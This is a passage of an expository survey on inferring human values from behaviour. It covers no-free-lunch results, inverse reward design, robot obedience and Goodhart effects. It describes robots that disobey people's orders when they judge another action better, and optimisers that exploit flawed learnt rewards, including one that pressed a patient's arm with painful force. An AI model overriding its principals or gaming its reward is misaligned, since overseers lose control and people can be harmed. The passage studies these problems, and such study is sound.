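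If the observer must hand over one of two goods, worth 1 and 2 in an unknown order, the largest possible regret is 1. Tossing a fair coin gives an average regret of 0.5 whichever order is true, and no other rule guarantees a lower average. An observer with some reason to favour one order can do better on average, but by Theorem 1 that reason cannot come from the policy alone.

### Why simplicity does not help

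Scientists also face endless theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simple ones. The same preference is the usual way around results like Theorem 1, which computer scientists call "no free lunch" theorems. The planner that ignores its reward function looks contrived, so an observer might hope that preferring simple explanations would rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They then construct three pairs, called degenerate because either the planner or the reward function in each is trivial. The table applies them to the woman who takes the stairs to her office every morning.

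| Planner | Reward function | What a helper would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: ignores rewards and produces her actual policy | 0 for everything | Anything, because nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing exactly what she does now |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Make her do something else |

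All three pairs predict her behaviour perfectly and are short. The simplest pair compatible with her policy has some length L. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines of program turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If those lines have length c, each degenerate pair has a length of at most L + c, so none is much longer than the simplest pair. Similarly, reversing the signs of any planner and its reward function adds at most c, because it takes only two minus signs.

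If the observer's prior halves with every extra bit of program and c is 10 bits, each degenerate pair has at least 1/1024 of the probability of the simplest pair. That would be tolerable if the true pair were the simplest. But if the true pair is 100 bits longer than the simplest, each degenerate pair is at least 2⁹⁰ times as probable as the true pair, and no observation of behaviour will change that ratio.

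Other definitions of simplicity work little better. An observer could penalise programs that run slowly, but this would not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Nor would it exclude the other two pairs if the planner can read the reward function's program and take a shortcut. Penalising only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one part with almost no complexity. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table but admit mixtures, such as a woman who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

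### The step without a proof

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. They only conjecture, informally, that the reasonable pair, meaning the one in line with human judgements about rationality, is far from it. Nobody can yet define "reasonable" formally, and they note that a formal definition would probably solve the problem by itself.

They give several arguments for the conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify how far each of a person's actions falls short of what would serve that person best. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. To account for this, the pair must include the size of the effect for each person and product, and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is reasonable. In one study, American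 and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular division into planner and values therefore contains information about who made it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make the division, without success.

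An earlier draft assumed that a person's biases remain complex even for someone who already knows the whole policy. In the published 2018 reviews from the NIPS conference, one reviewer also questioned this, calling it a strong assumption made without justification. The reviewer added that the constant c might be large, in which case "among the simplest" would cover an enormous number of pairs. The reviewer later accepted the explanation of the assumption, but still thought the no-free-lunch theorem added little to Everitt's. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without an experiment on people.

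Critics in online discussions have raised a sharper objection, that the reasonable pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because the behaviour is complex too. If a person's brain does contain desires and an imperfect way of pursuing them, the shortest program for the behaviour might well contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true pair, because they would have to include it to produce the policy. By the same reasoning, if a long search fails, we can conclude only that the true pair is hard to find.

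This objection seems right about the argument from detail and the argument from failed searches. The argument from disagreement is harder to answer. If two observers agree about everything a person would do in every situation and still disagree about which actions are mistakes, the policy doesn't determine who is right, and choosing between their accounts takes extra information. Each independent yes-or-no question they disagree about takes one bit to settle, so the total could be one bit or a thousand, and nobody has measured how many such questions there are. The critics also assume that one part of the brain holds the values and another pursues them. The shortest description of a brain may have dozens of parts, and the observer would still have to decide whether to count habit or fear as a value or as an obstacle, which is the question simplicity was supposed to answer.

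The argument also depends on the programming language. In some contrived languages, the single character 0 stands for the reasonable pair, and everything else takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their theorem to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language in general is an old and open problem. A language that could express the right pair briefly would have to contain a lot of knowledge about people. Everyday English, with its words for temptation, forgetting and regret, may be closer to such a language than any programming language, but a short description in English would then reflect the knowledge built into its vocabulary rather than the simplicity of the pair.

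### The comparison with physics

Critics object that the argument, if sound, may also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, but a degenerate explanation could put the whole history of the universe into the laws and leave the initial conditions empty. Physicists don't worry about this, so critics ask why people who study preferences should worry about the same problem.

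*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later essay by Armstrong, answers with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever favour general relativity over the angel theory, but the choice between them makes no practical difference because both make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's values can also make identical predictions, but a machine that acts on one will behave very differently from a machine that acts on the other.

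A reader's comment on the essay gives the example of two observers. One concludes that a person doesn't really want coffee and drinks it only because of some weakness. The other notices that people who try heroin behave as if they want more, and concludes that everyone wants heroin and that abstaining is a mistake. Either observer can adjust the planner until the account fits everything the person does. Most of us accept something like the first account and reject the second, but we don't choose between them by comparing their length.

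Physicists sometimes need to separate laws from conditions, for example to work out what would have happened under different conditions. They can often create those conditions and watch. To do the same with people, an observer would have to give someone different values and see what behavior the same planner produces. Ordinary observation shows the planner applied to only one reward function, the person's own.

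### Whether a few constraints would be enough

Two or three extra requirements would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table. One proposal from the online debate scores each pair by how well it predicts behaviour and by whether the reward function alone gives higher numbers to things people do than to things they don't do, such as stabbing themselves. It also penalises complexity, more heavily in the reward function than in the planner. The zero-reward and anti-greedy pairs fail the second test. The heavier penalty counts against the greedy pair, which stores the whole policy in its reward function.

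Defenders of the result agree that such constraints remove many bad answers, but they doubt that what remains is safe to act on. They argue that slightly less degenerate pairs will pass the new tests, and that by the time the observer has excluded those too, it will have specified the right pair by hand. Neither side has shown how many constraints are needed, so this part of the dispute is still open.

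But the proposed test requires that people mostly do what they value, which is itself a claim about human rationality. It leads to a sensible conclusion about stabbing, but a doubtful one about someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann call such claims normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and the observer has to start with them because they can't be inferred from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few minimal assumptions will let the observer infer the rest from enough data.

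### What human observers assume

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions not learned from observing behaviour. People also have their own experience of wanting to do something and failing, but to use it as evidence about anyone else, they have to assume that other people are similar.

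Experiments give some idea of what the shared assumptions are. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave students 47 cards, each showing someone's choice between bags of candy. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one candy, X. The strongest evidence was picking X alone over four other single candies. Picking a bag with X and three more candies over a bag with just one candy was weak evidence, since almost anyone would take the fuller bag.

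The researchers compared these orderings with the predictions of a Bayesian model, which assumes that the values of the candies in a bag add up and that people choose by the Boltzmann rule. Although no parameters were fitted to the students' answers, the model's ordering had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ordering, where 1 means identical order. For other students, who judged choices between sets of electric shocks, the correlation was 0.90.

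The exact choice rule hardly mattered for the candy. A rule with normally distributed noise gave a correlation of 0.97, and one that made the probability of a choice proportional to its value gave 0.96. Accounting for how likely the choice would have been anyway did matter. An observer who considered only how probable each choice was for someone whose favourite was X produced an ordering that correlated negatively with the students' (−0.51), because a person offered only one bag is certain to take it, whatever they like.

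Jern and colleagues also tried to explain the orderings with rules of thumb, such as counting the candies that the person gave up. They combined ten of these rules, fitted their weights to most of the cards, and tested the combination on the rest. The average correlation was 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks, well below the Bayesian observer's. But for 21 of the 39 students in the shock analysis, a single rule of thumb accounted for their individual answers better than the Bayesian model did, though the rule was not the same for every student.

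In one part of a second experiment, 20 people online compared two choosers. One took X over two other single candies. The other took a bag containing X and a second candy over two other bags of two candies. The first chooser took fewer candies, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but the second turned down more, which also suggests a stronger liking. Participants were slightly inclined to think the first chooser liked X more, as the model predicts. In a third experiment, participants did not expect the choosers to maximise utility perfectly.

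These results fit the idea that people share an assumption that choices are noisy but well directed, but they also show that much of the agreement comes from assumptions about the values themselves. Everyone took for granted that candy is pleasant and shocks are not. An observer who thought that people choose the candy they like least would have reversed the whole order, and nothing on the cards would have contradicted the reversed order. Because the choosers were hypothetical, the experiments measure how well people agree with the model and with one another, but don't test whether people or the model are right about what real choosers want.

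### A short list of planners

One way to supply a normative assumption is to consider only some planners. Evans and colleagues do this when they allow an agent to be a hyperbolic discounter or to have false beliefs, and infer these features together with its preferences. Theorem 1 does not rule out this approach, because it relies on planners that they exclude.

In the running example, a short list of possible kinds of agent lets the observer infer both the value of the later good and the weight the agent gives to delayed goods. The agent in H2 gives the later good only 0.3 of its worth when it involves a wait. This agent takes the good now 69% of the time when the later good involves a wait, and 12% of the time when it doesn't. Suppose the observer knows that beta is 2 and that the agent may give delayed goods any weight between 0 and 1. The choices without a wait show that the later good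 is worth 2, and the other choices then show that the weight is 0.3. Rawat and Rust (2024) report a more general result, that an observer can identify both the rewards and the discount factors by watching experts with different planning horizons.

The list still has to be right. As the previous sections explained, a patient agent whose good spoils while it waits would make the same choices, and so would a perverse agent with reversed values. The observer has excluded the patient agent by assuming that the good doesn't spoil, and the perverse agent by leaving it off the list.

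### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward function as inputs and producing a policy. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This excludes planners that behave arbitrarily in each new task, but not the perverse planner, which can be perverse in all of them. They therefore added one of two further assumptions.

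In the first case, the observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks. The network learns from those tasks how the demonstrator plans, and the observer then looks for the rewards that would make the network act as the demonstrator does in the others. This comes close to the missing experiment because it shows how one planner acts on many different reward functions. In the second case, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The observer first trains the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

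The tests used simulated demonstrators in random grids of 196 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. There were six types of demonstrator: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, naive hyperbolic discounting and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting. Each type also had a noisy version. Each score below is the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal agent would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over the six types.

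| How the observer treated the planner | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learnt from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that started near optimal and then adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Network that learnt with neither assumption | 3% | 3% |
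| Exact calculation for a nearly optimal agent | 96% | 48% |

The network that learnt with neither assumption inferred almost worthless rewards. It still best predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls moved, getting 72% right, compared with 64% for the network that started near optimal. It also best predicted the actions of both kinds of hyperbolic discounter. Choosing between these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one with almost worthless rewards, which is consistent with the theorem.

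Known rewards helped most when the demonstrators were noisy hyperbolic discounters. The method that used known rewards scored about 99% for these demonstrators, while the method that assumed near-optimality scored about 76%. When the demonstrators were close to optimal, the method that assumed near-optimality did as well or better, because its assumption was true and the other method didn't use it.

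Shah and colleagues concluded that using an approximate network instead of an exact calculation loses far more than learning the biases gains. Their results support this only for demonstrators without noise. For the six noisy types, the exact calculation relied on a wrong model of the demonstrator and averaged 48%, far below either method that learnt. Better networks would reduce the loss, and the neural networks of 2019 are a poor guide to what current ones could do. The assumption that a person plans the same way in similar tasks is a more lasting problem, because someone may be patient with money and impatient with food. The researchers call this assumption very strong, and they tested none of the methods on real people.

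The observer also needs situations in which people's rewards are already known. It is reasonable to assume that professional tennis players want to win, and experimenters can pay people for a chosen result in laboratory tasks. But few such tasks resemble the decisions that matter most to people, such as whom to live with or when to retire, so the observer would need to assume that people's habits in the simple tasks carry over to those decisions.

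### A limit on how badly the agent does

A weaker assumption is that the agent's losses stay within some limit, whatever their cause. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with a declared limit on the losses of each of several demonstrators and keep every reward function under which all of them stay within their limits. They don't need to know whether the demonstrators are noisy, biased or badly informed.

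Suppose an observer applies this method to the agent that takes the good now 69% of the time. Under H1, the agent loses 1 whenever it takes the later good, an average of 0.31 per choice. Under H2, it loses 1 whenever it takes the good now, an average of 0.69 per choice. If the observer declares a limit of 0.5, only H1 remains. But if H2 is true, an agent that values the later good at 0.3 of its worth behaves the same way, and the observer has then excluded the true hypothesis. With a limit of 0.7, both hypotheses remain. The method is safe only if the declared limits are high enough, which Kim and colleagues state as an assumption of their theorems.

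When the limits are correct, each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of reward functions, and the true one always remains. Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how far the set shrinks. The first is that if some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal and their limits are small, the truly best policy is nearly best under every remaining reward function. The second applies even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as each badly wrong reward function is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit. This can happen only if the demonstrators' real losses are close to their declared limits, so an observer who declares very high limits to be safe learns little.

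The researchers tested the second guarantee in a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They measured how much the truly best policy would lose when judged by the rewards the observer had learnt, so 0 is ideal.

| Number of demonstrators | Limits on losses | Maximum-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method treats demonstrators' frequent actions as valuable, so it gave little weight to a portal that only one in 20 of them used. The method with limits could combine what each demonstrator did well. It also did better in a small test with a language model, where each of five demonstrators knew how to use one arithmetic tool.

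A limit on losses excludes the perverse agent if its losses would exceed the limit. It cannot exclude the agent that values nothing, because no behaviour incurs a loss when the reward is constant. Kim and colleagues handle this by choosing, from the remaining reward functions, one that maximises the demonstrators' advantage over some baseline behaviour. They assume that the baseline is much worse, which is another normative assumption. They also concede that the limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the results work. This check requires an independent way to recognise a good result, which the observer lacks for human values.

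### Regret, words and the agent's own view

People also say when they think they have made a mistake. Suppose the agent takes the good now three times and then says that it should have waited. After the three choices, an observer who assumed a weight of 0.3 for the later good assigns H1 a probability of 0.675. If the observer thinks that agents express such regret 60% of the time when they have chosen the worse good and 10% of the time when they have not, the remark lowers the probability of H1 to 0.26, more than offsetting the evidence from the three choices.

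Theorem 1 also covers speech, because speaking is part of a policy. An agent that says it should have waited might mean it, or it might say so because it wants sympathy or because its listeners admire patience. If it would say so equally often under H1 and H2, the remark is not evidence for either. Treating regret as a sign of error is therefore also a normative assumption, though a plausible one that most people share. It needs limits too, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order changes what people say about their own values and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

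Economists have proposed similar assumptions for judging what makes people better off. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggested ranking one option above another only if the agent never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose an agent chooses good A over good B when B involves a wait, but chooses B when it doesn't. Their rule then ranks neither good above the other. To rank them, the observer must set aside some of the choices as suspect, for example because the agent misunderstood its options. B ranks higher if the observer sets aside the choices that involve a wait, and A ranks higher if the observer sets aside the others.

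Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that we can identify people's mistakes from their choices by making an assumption about what they value. Suppose someone prefers a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands tails to one that pays $110 if it lands heads. If they care only about the money, they must mistakenly think that tails is more likely. Otherwise, they may just like tails. The assumption works well for coins because few people care how they land. It works less well for choices about food, family or work, where people may care about almost any feature of an option.

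Outside influence makes it even harder to separate a person's values from their rationality. If a manipulative advert leads someone to buy a product, an observer who assumes the person is rational will conclude that they really like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that another explanation fits equally well, in which the advert left the person's values unchanged but pushed them into acting against those values. The observer can't tell persuasion from manipulation without an assumption about which influences are legitimate.

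An observer who could look inside the agent might do better. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds cards that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this decision, yet both explain the call.

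If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. A program that estimates its chance of winning from the cards, and calls when that chance is above one half, has the goal of winning money. One that estimates its chance from Bob's behaviour, and calls when that chance is below one half, has the goal of letting Bob win. But the observer can tell these programs apart only by knowing that the number labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. Nothing in a human brain is labelled, so the observer would first have to work out which activity represents a belief about the cards and which represents a hope about Bob.

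## Inverse reward design and acting on uncertain values

Engineers specify a machine's goal by writing a reward function for it to pursue. Writing that function is also an action, and people often do it imperfectly, so an observer may still have to infer what the engineers want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tries out her reward function on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she never thought about. Her function contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight through.

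Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written function as evidence and infer the engineer's true reward function from it.

### From a written reward to a posterior

The method assumes that the designer can recognise good behaviour but can't fully describe it in numbers. She has a training environment, such as a map of dirt and grass, and she tends to write a reward function that makes the robot behave well there. This makes her a Boltzmann-rational agent whose available actions are reward functions. If R is her true reward function and W is the one she writes, the likelihood is

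P(W | R) = exp(β V(W, R)) / Z(R)

V(W, R) is the total reward, on average and as judged by R, that the robot earns in the training environment when it pursues W. Beta measures how reliably the designer picks a good function. Z(R) is the sum of exp(β V(W′, R)) over every function W′ that she could have written, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

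P(R | W) ∝ P(R) × exp(β V(W, R)) / Z(R)

Suppose the training map has one route over dirt and one over grass. The designer chooses between two reward functions, one that sends the robot over dirt and one that sends it over grass, and she writes the first. Beta is 2, and the robot starts with equal priors on three candidates for her true reward function.

| Candidate | Dirt route | Grass route | Lava | Probability of what she wrote | Posterior |
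|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes dirt, lava harmless | 1 | 0 | harmless | 0.881 | 0.47 |
| Likes dirt, lava harmful | 1 | 0 | harmful | 0.881 | 0.47 |
| Likes grass, lava harmless | 0 | 1 | harmless | 0.119 | 0.06 |

The robot learns that the designer probably prefers dirt, but it learns nothing about whether lava harms it. The training map has no lava, so any number she wrote for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The candidate reward functions that favour dirt therefore keep the same odds relative to one another as in the prior. The robot also learns nothing about any other feature that is absent from training.

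Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to how people interpret speech. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Leaving lava out of a reward function doesn't support a similar inference if mentioning it would have made no difference.

### The normalising term

Z(R) corrects for candidates that give high rewards to everything. If a candidate adds 100 to both routes, V rises by 100 whatever the designer writes. Z(R) cancels this extra 100, which would otherwise make the candidate seem overwhelmingly likely.

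Z(R) is difficult to compute because the designer may have had infinitely many reward functions to choose from, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out what each would make it do. Ramachandran and Amir's random walk doesn't avoid this difficulty, because Z(R) differs between candidates for R and so doesn't cancel in the ratios the walk uses. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable.

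Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first adds up the terms for a random sample of functions. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, so the robot can plan once for each sampled function, record how much of each feature it collects, and reuse these totals for every candidate R.

The second approximation replaces the sum over written functions with one over possible routes. The robot works out how it would behave in training if it pursued the written function, then applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen beta demonstrations of that behaviour. Beta is larger when the robot trusts the designer more. This approximation also shows that a written reward function is subject to the same ambiguities as observed behaviour, because the robot uses the function only for the behaviour it produces in training.

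### The Lavaland experiments

The 2017 tests used small simulated grids called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered lava. The inferring robot drew a sample of reward functions from its posterior and planned for the worst case among them.

In two simple versions, the robot had features that identified the terrain. One version had a separate feature for lava, and lava never appeared in training. In the other, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but at test time one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that takes its reward function literally can mistake lava for the target. The inferring robot can't tell which sensor the designer meant it to trust, so it goes to a target that both sensors register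 as one.

In two harder versions, no feature identified the terrain. The robot observed 50 numbers for each square, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She either fitted a linear formula to 1,000 readings from these terrains or trained a classifier to recognise them and attached the rewards to its output.

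The inferring robot reliably avoided lava in the simple versions and did much better than the literal robot when the designer had fitted a formula to the raw readings. All methods did worse with the classifier, partly because it could easily label at least one lava square as a target.

These results support the idea that a robot should stay uncertain about features absent from training, but they are weaker evidence for the model of the designer. No people took part, and in the simple versions the researchers chose the written reward functions at random. A robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would also have scored well, because the researchers counted only visits to lava.

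### When the designer did something else

A year later, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested the approach with people. Participants wrote a separate reward function for each training environment, and the observer multiplied the likelihoods to infer one common function. This took 51.4% less time than writing a single function for all the environments and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, averaged over a grid task and a robot-arm task. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. The researchers showed participants the behaviour their reward functions should produce, so the study tested how well people can express a given goal, not whether the observer can discover people's own goals.

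In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write reward functions for a simulated creature. The creature should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. 83% of the participants' functions led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners of the grid, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. This supports the idea that a written reward function is better evidence about some environments than about others.

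But many of the errors were systematic, and the Boltzmann model treats errors as random. Most participants rated how good each situation was without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. Under that participant's full reward function, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. An observer using inverse reward design would count the reward function as evidence that the participant wanted endless drinking.

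The method also fails if the designer copied the function from another project without checking it. Suppose there is an even chance that she copied it, and that a copied function is equally likely to send the robot over dirt or grass. In the example above, the evidence that she prefers dirt then falls from odds of 7.4 to 1 to odds of 2.2 to 1. An observer who ignores this possibility will be too confident. A copied function may instead reflect the careful choice of its original author, who may have wanted something else.

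The robot can also be wrong about where the designer tested the function. If she tested it on lava and the robot doesn't know, the robot will be needlessly cautious. It is more dangerous for the robot to believe she tested the function on lava when she didn't. Suppose crossing lava is worth 10 if it is harmless and −20 if it is harmful, going round is worth 6, and the written function sends the robot across. With a beta of 2, this false belief multiplies the robot's odds that lava is harmless by more than 10²². The method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) reduces this risk by proposing further environments to the designer, especially ones where the current function is likely to fail. In simulations, this recovered better rewards than proposing random environments or ones that looked difficult.

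Finally, the designer may never have considered some of the functions that the observer includes in Z(R). If her software cannot measure noise, she cannot penalise it, and an observer who thinks she could have may conclude that she doesn't mind a noisy robot. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) gives a similar example about demonstrations, in which an inexperienced user cannot keep a cup upright while guiding a robot arm. If the robot overestimates the user's skill, it concludes at any beta above zero that the user wanted to spill the drink. Freedman and colleagues advise assuming too many options rather than too few, which would make this mistake more likely.

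Today the designer may be a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model proposes several reward functions, trains a policy on each, keeps the function that works best and revises it. In one run, the best of eight functions led to success in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. These systems select functions that do well in the training environment, as inverse reward design assumes. But many of them judge success by a benchmark score, so an observer who reasons backwards from the chosen function will recover what the score measures, which may differ from what people want. One policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

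### Average reward or the worst case

A robot that has inferred a posterior still has to decide whether to cross the lava. Suppose the posterior probability that lava is harmful is 0.1.

| | Lava harmless | Lava harmful | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| Go round | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses, while one that plans for the worst case goes round. Crossing is better on average if the probability of 0.1 is right, but worse if the true probability is above 0.13. The training map gave the robot no evidence about this probability, so the choice depends on a small difference in the prior.

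Ramachandran and Amir showed that expected reward depends only on the average of the reward functions in the posterior, so it doesn't reflect how much those functions disagree. Caution gives some protection against a bad prior, but it can also make a robot miss out on rewards. If an unfamiliar square is equally likely to be worth 100 or −1, a robot that plans for the worst case will not step on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava.

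Asking the designer can be better than either rule. If she knows whether lava is harmful, the robot can cross it when it is safe and go round when it isn't, for an average of 9.6. That is 2.6 more than crossing without asking, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than 2.6. Her answer also matters more when the robot can't trust its prior.

Planning for the worst case also has a technical problem. Adding 30 to the reward for both routes if lava is harmful changes no preference, but crossing would then be worth 10 in either case, while going round would be worth 6 if lava is harmless and 36 if it is harmful. Crossing now has the better worst case, 10 rather than 6, so the cautious robot drives into the lava. Planning for expected reward avoids this problem because the average for both routes rises by the same amount.

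Worst-case planning therefore needs a reference point to make the candidates comparable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried setting the reward of the starting state to zero under every candidate, setting the reward of the average behaviour in training to zero, and adjusting for how much reward was available overall. The second worked best in their preliminary tests, perhaps because the training and test maps were very similar.

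They also compared taking the worst candidate for a whole route with taking the worst one separately at each step. The second rule is more cautious, because it can treat two terrains as harmful even if no single candidate makes both harmful. It also worked better. They suspect this is because a small sample may include a bad case for each terrain but no single candidate that is bad for all of them.

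### When to follow an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person at every step. The robot uses the orders to infer the person's values, and may disobey an order if it estimates that another action would serve those values better.

Suppose the person in the running example has ordered the immediate good three times. The robot assumes the person is patient and has a beta of 2, so it is almost certain of H1, the hypothesis that the later good is worth nothing. The person then orders the later good. The robot's probability for H1 falls only to 0.98, so it treats the order as a slip and hands over the immediate good.

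Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with the right prior and the right model of the person does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, if it acts on its average estimate of the person's values. It should obey every order only if the person never makes mistakes. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn the person's values.

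But if the person values the later good at 2 and usually neglects it because it involves a wait, the last order was the sensible one. In that case, the robot overruled the person on one of the few occasions when they asked for what was better for them.

Whether a wrong beta changes a robot's actions depends on how the robot estimates values. A robot that uses the reward function under which the orders are most probable will act as it would with the right beta, because the error changes only the scale of its estimate. A robot that averages over a posterior may act differently, because beta determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior. Suppose the prior for H1 is 0.1 and the robot has received three orders for the immediate good. It will hand over that good if it assumes a beta of 2, but the later good if it assumes 0.5.

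Missing features are a greater danger. If a person orders a detour around a laptop and the robot has no feature for laptops, the detour looks like a mistake. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they should have, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

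Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the reward function that best fits that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. With the right features, the actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot should keep obeying. The test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others in the long run. But it was designed for people who make random errors, so it would not detect that someone systematically neglects later benefits.

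### Two inferences that disagree

The robot may also have two sources of evidence that conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One method infers from her words that she prefers toast, and another infers from her behaviour that she prefers cake. At least one method must have a wrong model of her.

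Bayes' rule can give a strange answer here. Suppose the first method gives probabilities of 0.899 to toast, 0.001 to cake and 0.1 to pasta, while the second swaps the figures for toast and cake. With equal priors and independent evidence, multiplying them gives pasta a probability of 0.85, although it was unlikely under both methods. This happens only because toast and cake each got 0.001 from one of the methods, while pasta got 0.1 from both.

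Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead widen the posterior to cover behaviour between the two recommendations. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, picks a random proportion, such as 30%, and simulates behaviour in which that share comes from an agent pursuing the first reward function and the rest from an agent pursuing the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that would produce the same mixture on average. Repeating this with other proportions gives a range of reward functions.

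They prove that following any function in this range is at least as good, by the true reward, as following the worse of the two original functions. This guarantee is of little use if both originals are bad.

A second version of the method also covers the possibility that each original function is wrong about a different feature. Before mixing the behaviour, it considers every way of taking some weights from one function and the rest from the other. Suppose the first function values cake at 3, toast at 0 and pasta at 1, and the second values cake at 0, toast at 3 and pasta at 1. Only the second version of the method includes a function that values only pasta.

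The difference affected what a simulated robot did in a kitchen with one jar of flour. The robot tried to avoid actions that would prevent it from satisfying a reward function it still considered possible. Cake and toast both require dough, but pasta uses the flour directly. Under the first version, the robot should make dough and then wait to learn more, whereas under the second it should leave the flour alone. A wider posterior protects the robot against more mistakes but leaves it fewer safe actions.

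### Searching against a learnt reward

A reward function that is right about most situations can still be dangerous to optimise. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this with simulated robots that learnt rewards from people's comparisons of short clips or from simulated comparisons. At each step, the planner generated 256 possible plans by varying the actions of a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour. It scored the plans with the learnt reward and acted on their weighted average. Under gentle search the weights are fairly even, while under hard search nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring plans.

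The table shows the average true reward that the robots earned.

| Task and source of the comparisons | Copied policy | Gentle search, learnt reward | Hard search, learnt reward | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, simulated | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, one person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
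| Sliding a plate, simulated | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

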